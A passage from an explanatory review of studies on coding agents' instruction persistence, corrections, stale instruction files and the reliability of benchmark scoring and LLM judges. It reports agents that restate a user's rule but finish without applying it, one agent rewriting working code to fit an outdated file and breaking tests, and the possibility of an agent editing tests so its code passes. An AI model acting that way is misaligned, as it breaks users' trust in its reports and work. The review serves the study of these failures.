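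The last two columns make the fading look worse than it is. An agent that meets each of 13 constraints 80% of the time, independently, will meet all of them in only 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, of turns, and later turns tend to have more constraints. The compliance rate is a fairer measure of fading, and for the two best models it hardly changed after the sixth turn. However, only the longer sequences reach turns 9 and 10, so the columns don't cover exactly the same projects.

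Constraints in project files lasted better than constraints in user messages. The file constraints may have been easier, so the researchers took 30 sequences and moved the same constraints to the system prompt or the first user message. Agents usually followed them best when they were in the file.

Replacing a constraint was harder for the agents than adding one, and the researchers suspect the old version interfered. In *SEQUOR*, a new constraint brought accuracy back up, but it was the only one in force. A coding agent has a dozen others to follow and a project full of code written under the old rule, which may explain the different results. A user who changes a rule halfway through should probably also ask the agent to find and update the code that followed the old one.

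### Carrying a correction into the next task

A new task often starts in a new conversation, which doesn't contain the old correction unless something has saved it. Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of supplying it, including saved rules and memories. They took 32 long transcripts of one user working with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which an agent went against one of the user's corrections. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks on the user's preferences, such as removing temporary files before finishing. The task descriptions didn't mention the preferences, and the saved rules and memories came only from the other 123 cases.

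| What the agent received besides the task | Average compliance, six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system for agents | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with criteria for when they apply and checks on the result | 70.1% |

Agents still broke 45% of the preferences when they could see all the rules. Narrowing the list to the relevant rules didn't help, so the number of rules wasn't the main problem. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan but finished without applying it. In others, it treated the preference as less important than completing the task.

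An agent can easily agree to "Remove debug files before stopping" and then neglect it during a long task. A check of the result catches this. With the check added, the rule applies whenever a task may create files, and someone or something must look for leftovers before the agent finishes.

The sample is small and comes from one person. With 29 checks and six models, one percentage point is less than two judgments, so the difference between 54.0% and 55.0% is too small to be meaningful. The best condition also changed both the form of the rules and the checking.

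A larger experiment gives some evidence that checking itself helps, though many violations remained. The researchers' system, also called *TellOnce*, turns corrections into rules, checks the agent's work against them and can ask for up to three revisions. On a general test for agents, with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 49.8% of rounds when it received the selected rules as text and in 34.7% with the full system. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 84.7% to 68.8%.

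A rule learned from a passing remark can spoil later work, so the system stores a rule only if the user's own words support it and its scope is clear. For example, it stores a lasting rule from "in this project, do not add new dependencies" but not from "For this refactor only, add no dependencies."

### When the rule is out of date

An instruction can also remain in place after it is out of date. A team might use an instruction file to tell its agents to use `print` for status messages, later move the whole project to Python's `logging` module, and forget to update the file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with conflicts like this. They asked Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each project. Every feature required four or five choices between the file's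 convention and the code's.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs matched the file. In one reply, it seemed to treat the code as the problem, describing the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to fit the outdated convention, which broke the project's original tests in 17 cases.

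The researchers then told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. They added this as one sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, neither rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

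Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software inserts the file in a user message, as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of the model. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a direct instruction to follow the code would probably have worked whatever caused the original preference.

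It is also debatable whether the agents were wrong. In the experiment, the file was always the outdated source, but a team could write "use `logging`" in the file on the day it decides to abandon `print`, while every module still uses `print`. The agent would see the same kind of conflict, and the added sentence would make it follow the convention the team wants to drop. The sentence is a good default for neglected files, which are common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after their first version. Asking the agent to report conflicts is useful in either case, because the team knows which source is current.

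### Writing an instruction that lasts

For the form of a reply, the user can state the duration and the likely exception in one message:

> For the rest of this conversation, reply with only the code, including when you correct a mistake. If I ask a question, answer it in words.

This removes the ambiguity, but the instruction can still fade, so the user may have to repeat it after a long stretch of other work or a compaction.

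A rule for a whole project belongs in the instruction file, and it should state what to do if the existing code disagrees. The user who wants lower medians everywhere might write:

> In this project, always use the lower of the two middle values for a median. If existing code does otherwise, follow this rule in new code and tell me about the old code.

Here the rule takes precedence over the code because this user is introducing a new convention. Xu and Wu's sentence sets the opposite order. When both sentences are present, the more specific one should apply, but it would be safer to state that explicitly.

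Even a well-written rule can fail. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and advises developers to write instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". A concrete rule also makes an automatic check possible. For the medians function, one line is enough:

```python
assert medians([9, 1, 2], [10, 4]) == (2, 4)
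```

The line fails if a later edit brings back the ordinary median, even if the rule is no longer in the model's input. A script can also reject a reply that has text outside the code block. But an agent that can edit files may change the test to match its code, so the user should check any changes to the tests before trusting that they pass.

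## How the failures are measured and how far the scores can be trusted

The `assert` line for `medians` is a test, which runs the code and compares the result with an expected value. A script that rejects text outside the code block applies a fixed rule to the reply without running the code. Both methods take little compute and give the same result every time, but a reply can pass either one and still be something no user would want.

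| Reply to "only the code" | Test: [3, 1, 2] and [10, 4] give 2 and 7 | Rule: nothing but code |
|---|---|---|
| The correct function with three paragraphs of prose | Pass | Fail |
| `return median(a + b)`, without prose | Fail | Pass |
| The correct function with forty lines of new input checks | Pass | Pass |
| A function that returns 2 and 7 for any input | Pass | Pass |

A second test with other numbers would catch the last reply. Catching the third reply requires comparing its code with the earlier code, for example by calculating the excess edit, as Zhu and colleagues do. An LLM judge might catch both replies, but it also makes mistakes.

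### A rule check for "only the code"

For a request to send a Python function, a simple version of the rule could look like this:

```python
import ast

FENCE = "`" * 3

def only_code(reply, allow_fence):
    lines = reply.strip().splitlines()
    if (allow_fence and len(lines) > 2
            and lines[0].startswith(FENCE) and lines[-1] == FENCE):
        lines = lines[1:-1]
    try:
        tree = ast.parse("\n".join(lines))
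    except SyntaxError:
        return False
    return any(isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) for node in tree.body)
```

The check removes a Markdown fence if the researcher allows one, then tests whether the rest is valid Python. "Here is the function:" is not valid Python, so a reply that opens with it fails. The last line requires at least one function, because otherwise an empty reply would pass.

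Suppose a model answers ten such requests. Six replies contain a fenced function and nothing else, two contain a bare function, and two start with a sentence. The same replies score 80% if the check allows fences and 20% if it doesn't. The fairer score is 80% if the replies are shown in a chat window and 20% if a program saves each whole reply as a file.

*Specification Before Generation* (2026), a study of prompts for business software, uses a scorer that removes any code fence and records that it did so. The study publishes the raw replies unchanged, so a reader could recalculate the results under a stricter rule. It also tested its checkers on programs written to fail or pass, and all 50 tests gave the intended result.

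Even once the treatment of code fences is settled, the rule wrongly accepts replies that put a paragraph of explanation inside a comment. It also wrongly rejects replies that contain only the corrected `return` line, which some users would prefer.

Explanations around the code can also make a model look worse at programming than it is. *TreeCoder* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two small open models, kept adding them even when told to output only code. They scored close to zero on a set of short Python tasks. When the researchers blocked explanations during generation, the models produced reliable code in over 30% and over 40% of cases.

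### What LLM judges get wrong

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of constraints on coding agents, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 89.4% of 480 items, a kappa of 0.78. Kappa was higher, at 0.86, for items that a fixed rule could decide, such as which parts of a project the agent had changed, but researchers have the least need for a judge on those items.

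Long records are harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read certain files, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking everything the agent did.

Judges of code can also be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each model rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

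Judges with those error rates would give very different scores to the same 100 replies, of which 80 are good. A judge that rejects 2% of good replies and accepts 3.5% of bad ones would report a success rate of 79%. One that rejects 59% of good replies and accepts the same share of bad ones would report 34%. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even on the same tasks.

The same paper cites older work in which a judge required error handling that the task didn't need. Such a judge would be a poor measure of over-editing, because it might rate the version with unnecessary input checks higher. The presentation of the answers also matters, since Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured much larger losses when a judge received the answers in pairs.

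### One instruction or the whole task

The share of instructions a model follows does not determine the share of tasks in which it follows all of them. Suppose a model follows 90% of instructions and every task has five. If failures are independent, the model follows all five in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of tasks. If failures cluster in a few difficult tasks, up to 90% of tasks could be perfect. If no task has more than one failure, only 50% are perfect.

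Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeIF*, use four measures:

- **Complete satisfaction** is the share of tasks in which the code meets every instruction.
- **Soft satisfaction** is the share of instructions met in each task, averaged over the tasks.
- **Rigorous satisfaction** is the same average, but an instruction counts only if the code also meets any instructions it depends on.
- **Consistent continuity satisfaction** is the longest unbroken run of met instructions, divided by the number of instructions in the task and averaged over the tasks.

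The differences are easiest to see with a single reply:

```python
from statistics import median

def get_medians(a, b):
    # One median per list
    return median(a), median(b)
```

| Instruction | Met? |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the function `medians` | No |
| 2. Give `medians` two parameters (depends on 1) | Yes |
| 3. Use the `statistics` module | Yes |
| 4. Write no comments | No |
| 5. Use a single `return` statement | Yes |
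| 6. Return a pair | Yes |

Complete satisfaction is 0, because two instructions failed. Soft satisfaction is 4/6, or 67%. Rigorous satisfaction is 3/6, or 50%, because the second instruction loses credit along with the first. The longest run of met instructions is two, so the last measure is 2/6, or 33%.

That last measure depends on the order of the list. Moving "write no comments" to the end would raise the score from 33% to 67% without changing any code. The measure makes sense when the instructions form a sequence of steps, but is hard to interpret otherwise.

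*CodeIF* has 1,200 tasks in four programming languages, with about 13 instructions each. GPT-4 judged the replies, and its verdicts correlated with those of human experts at 0.87. On the harder half of the tasks, the best model met every instruction only 36.2% of the time. A model with a 93% chance of meeting each instruction, independently of the others, would get about the same score, so a model can score this low while following most of its instructions. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before. None of the four measures checks whether the code works, so a function that returns the wrong medians could score 100% on all of them.

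### Working code and compliant code

Two benchmarks from 2025 score both compliance and correctness in plain chat, without follow-ups. *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 810 problems in eight programming languages, each with an English and a Chinese version. Every problem has two check functions, one for the code's results and one for whether the code follows the instructions. The table gives the pass rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the English versions.

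| Language | Code correct | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 47.6% | 31.4% |
| Java | 37.3% | 7.8% |
| C++ | 29.0% | 6.0% |
| Shell | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Average of all eight | 38.5% | 22.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at following instructions than at writing correct code. The averages for leading models fit this, but the order is reversed in Shell and for some very small models. The absolute scores are low partly because annotators removed questions that half of a group of leading models could answer.

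The averages also leave out the share of replies that are both correct and compliant, which a user would care about most. For Claude, that share could be anything from 0 to 22.6%. The table also lists identical scores for o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini in every language and on both measures, which is almost certainly a copying error.

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) reports a joint score. Its 1,000 Python tasks have an average of seven constraints each, such as rounding the output to two decimal places or using a particular library.

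| Model | Average share of constraints met | Every constraint met | Every constraint met and code correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B follow instructions about equally well, but GPT-4o has a much higher joint score. Even when a reply met every constraint, its code was correct only 73% of the time for GPT-4o and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

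The failures also seem to cluster. At GPT-4o's average rate, independent failures on seven constraints would leave about 58% of tasks perfect, and the actual figure is 65.6%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 39% to 66% for strong models, which leaves out o3-mini's 84%.)

The joint scores are less certain than the compliance scores. GPT-4o-mini judged both compliance and correctness without running the code. Gunnu and colleagues compared its compliance verdicts with those of two developers and found a kappa of 0.83, but they report no such comparison for correctness. Since *IFEvalCode* runs the code and *CIFE* doesn't, their scores can't be combined into one estimate of the gap.

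### More constraints, less working code

For coding agents, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, kept the task fixed and added constraints on the structure of the code. Each agent had to build the server part of a blogging site from scratch, with the same 19 operations every time. At the lowest level, the researchers specified only the web framework. Further levels added one, two or three of these constraints:

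- a four-layer structure for the code
- a particular database
- a particular library for accessing the database

A fixed set of 291 assertions tested the finished site. Separate programs scanned the code for constraint violations, and any violation reduced the run's score to zero. The table compares the lowest level with the highest.

| Agent software and model | Assertions passed, lowest level | Assertions passed, highest level | Perfect runs, lowest level | Perfect runs, highest level |
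|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi K2.5 | 85.4% | 53.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 48.0% | 58.3% | 25.0% |

Across the eight combinations that passed more than half of the assertions at the lowest level, the rate fell by an average of 30 points. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. MiniMax passed the most assertions in this table but had the fewest perfect runs, because a run with even one failed assertion isn't perfect. The shares of perfect runs are also noisy, since these three models had only 12 runs per level and a single run changes the share by 8.3 percentage points.

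The agents mostly kept to the constraints, but their code stopped working, so the result shouldn't be read as agents forgetting their instructions. Without the penalty for violations, the average fall in score would still be 28 points. Of the failed Qwen3-Coder-Next runs that the researchers classified, 1% failed because of a constraint violation, while 71% had errors in the program's logic.

The kind of constraint mattered more than the number. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered the assertion rate by 19 points on average and requiring the four-layer structure lowered it by 9, while the two database libraries lowered it by less than 2. GPT-5.2 did better at the highest level than one level below (48.0% compared with 27.1%), perhaps because naming the library left less to guess. A required database makes the program harder to write, so the drop reflects both harder programming and having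 more rules to follow. Newer versions of all the tested models now exist.

### Building a user from a recorded session

None of these benchmarks includes a user who reacts to the work. Researchers can't resend the messages from a recorded session to a new agent, because "don't commit yet" makes no sense if that agent hasn't committed anything. Instead, they use a language model to play the user, as Laban and colleagues did with their split requests.

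*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds its simulated user from 89 real sessions with coding agents. In three runs, Claude Opus 5.5 drafts, reviews and revises a list of what the user wanted. Each entry gives what would satisfy the user and, where relevant, what has to happen before they ask for it.

In one session, the user wanted a command to print its help text in certain cases. A review then suggested adding a short hint, and the user asked for it. In a replay, the simulated user asks for the hint only if a review suggests one again. In one replay the review didn't, so the simulated user never asked for the hint.

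After each turn by the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna checks which wishes the agent has met and which new ones now apply. It then writes the next message in the user's style, based on details such as how long their messages usually are and whether they say "please".

#### Comparing the simulator with real people

Kim and colleagues compared the simulator with the real user by stopping the recordings before each user reply and having the simulator write its own. Another model rated how similar the two replies were in content and style. On a scale from 0 to 100, the simulator scored 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 when it wrote three in a row, with its own earlier messages replacing the user's. The best earlier simulator scored 51.3 and 40.4, even though its prompt contained the user's actual later messages.

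These scores are modest, but a simulator can be good without reproducing every message, as long as it treats a better agent differently from a worse one. To test this, the researchers told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. With one simulator, the more careful agent did better in 52 tasks and worse in 23, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. With the three other simulators, the win rate was between 51% and 56%, which could be due to chance.

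As a more direct check, sixteen real users supplied their own sessions and read the simulated replies. They marked 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found their simulated selves too formal, and three said theirs kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

#### How the simulator's errors affect the score

In 52% of the replays, the simulated user asked for at least one thing the real user had never wanted, such as another look at the changes. It asked for something too early in 33% and left out a request that still applied in 21%. A language model counted these errors, and its agreement with a researcher's labels had a kappa of 0.65.

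Extra requests matter because the score depends on the number of messages:

*score = share of goals met × (messages from the real user + 1) ÷ (messages from the simulated user + 1)*

Both counts leave out the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 60% of the goals and both users send five messages, giving a score of 60. If the simulated user makes one unnecessary request, the score drops to 60 × 6/7, or about 51, although the agent performed no worse. Such errors cancel out in a ranking only if they affect all agents about equally.

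Kim and colleagues used the simulator to rank five models running in the same agent software. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 81.6, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 78.0 and GPT-6 Sol with 77.2. The two Claude models met almost the same share of goals, about 65%, so their order depended largely on how many messages they needed. Kimi K3 met slightly more goals than GPT-6 Luna but ranked below it because it needed more messages. The ranking also depended on the user, with GPT-6 Sol first when the opening request was detailed and Claude Opus 5.5 first when it was brief. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences may not hold if the test is repeated.

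The scores can miss some over-editing because the simulated user doesn't react to anything that the recorded session gives no evidence about. If the original user never mentioned comments, for example, the simulated user doesn't object when a new agent fills the code with them, and the agent loses no points.

### When the simulated user has a checklist

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes coding tasks from existing benchmarks and adds requirements that suit a type of user, rather than trying to imitate particular people. A first-time contributor, for example, wants the fix kept separate from changes already in the project and an honest account of which tests failed. A separate program stores the requirements and controls when each one is revealed, so the language model playing the user can't invent new ones.

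An agent succeeds only if it completes the original task and meets every added requirement. The top scores on the 100 public tasks were 48% for GPT-6 Astra, 42% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluation errors and tasks that never ran also count as failures, so the lowest scores don't measure ability alone.

The original task's tests would have missed many of the failures. Of the 874 runs whose code passed them, 179 (20.5%) failed the user's requirements.

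Removing those requirements raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate from 19% to 45%, but Wang and colleagues had tried to choose tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve in their original form and failed with the added requirements. That selection would produce a gap for this model even if the requirements were no great obstacle in general. Testing a model that wasn't used to select the tasks would give a fairer estimate.

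Revealing all the requirements at the start made almost no difference, with 20% success instead of 19%, though this comparison was run only once. Laban and colleagues found large losses when a request arrived in pieces, but they split up the task itself, whereas most of what arrived later here concerned how to carry out and present the work.

#### Failures that come from the evaluation

Two software experts reviewed 148 of the judge's verdicts on individual requirements and agreed with 71.0% of them (kappa 0.47). When the judge accepted a requirement as met, the experts agreed 89.2% of the time, but it accepted only 74.5% of the requirements they considered met. Most of these verdicts came from the middle of a session. If the final verdicts were no more accurate and the errors were independent, an agent that met two requirements would get credit for both only 56% of the time.

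By contrast, the judge that classified failures for Dente and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.975. It had server logs and test results that usually made the cause obvious, whereas "explain the repair" leaves much more room for disagreement.

A verdict in the middle of a session can also change what the agent receives. In one session with GPT-6 Luna, the judge couldn't confirm that the agent had left a user's file alone, because the record of the starting state lacked the file's contents. The control program therefore withheld the rest of the task until the session ran out of turns. The agent passed 7 of 20 hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 19 of 20 when it had the whole task from the start. The final judge decided that the agent had met the requirement about the file.

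The simulated user can also cause wasted work. In another session, GPT-6.1 Sol had fixed the code and its tests passed, but the simulated user's view of the changes was empty. The simulated user asked for fresh evidence three times, and the agent reran the same tests twice. The agent still passed, but a score that counted messages would have penalised it.

### What a sound test of corrections needs

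A test of how models handle corrections has to include false ones, because otherwise a model that always gives way gets full marks. It also needs a message without a correction, to show how many changes would happen anyway. For the medians function, this gives four cases:

| Code in the conversation | User's next message | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| `return median(a + b)` | "This should return one median per list" | The function returns both medians |
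| `return median(a), median(b)` | "This returns only one number" | The function stays the same, and the model says why |
| `return median(a + b)` | "Try again" | Control: how often the model fixes the mistake unaided |
| `return median(a), median(b)` | "Try again" | Control: how often the model breaks correct code unaided |

Every model should start from the same code, which the researcher can place in the conversation as an earlier reply. If each model corrects its own mistakes, the strongest model is tested only on the problems that were hardest for it, which may make its correction rate look poor.

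The test should report the rates for the first two cases separately. Suppose one model fixes 90% of the faulty functions but abandons 40% of the correct ones, while another fixes 65% and abandons 15%. If the test has equal numbers of faulty and correct functions, both models handle 75% of the cases correctly, but most users would find them very different to work with.

The scoring also has to cover what should stay the same. In the first case, that includes the function's name, its arguments, and any earlier limit such as "only the code". A few tests of behaviour that already worked would catch a fix that breaks something else. *AgentLens* (2026) includes a rule that fails a run if the agent changes any file outside an allowed set. That rule can't detect an unnecessary rewrite inside an allowed file, so a measure of edit size is still useful.

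Finally, one attempt per case is too few. A model that handles a correction properly 80% of the time will do so three times in a row only about half the time. The wording of each correction should also vary. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measures how reliably a model follows slightly altered versions of the same prompt, and the same approach would suit corrections.

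Repeating a test on a few programs is no substitute for testing many different ones. If one model fixes 60% of 50 programs and another fixes 70% of a different 50, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points. Giving both models the same programs narrows the margin, but testing them on 50 versions of the medians function would still show little about how they handle other code.

### Which benchmarks are near their ceiling

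Some of the easier measures leave little room for improvement. In *CIFE*, o3-mini already met 96.7% of individual constraints in 2025, so that average can hardly distinguish current models, though the joint score of 72.0% left more room. Pass@1 is also close to its limit in the bug-fixing test by Zhu and colleagues, but the models still differ in the size of their edits.

The published scores for *CodeIF*, *IFEvalCode* and *Constraint decay* are much lower, but they come from older models, so they don't show how difficult these tests are for current ones. *PersonaCodeBench* has results from late 2026, with a best score of 48%. Models may have less room to improve than that score suggests, because the judge sometimes rejects work that experts would accept, and the highest achievable score may therefore be well below 100%. The researchers could estimate it by having experts complete a sample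 of the tasks and counting how many of their solutions the judge passes.
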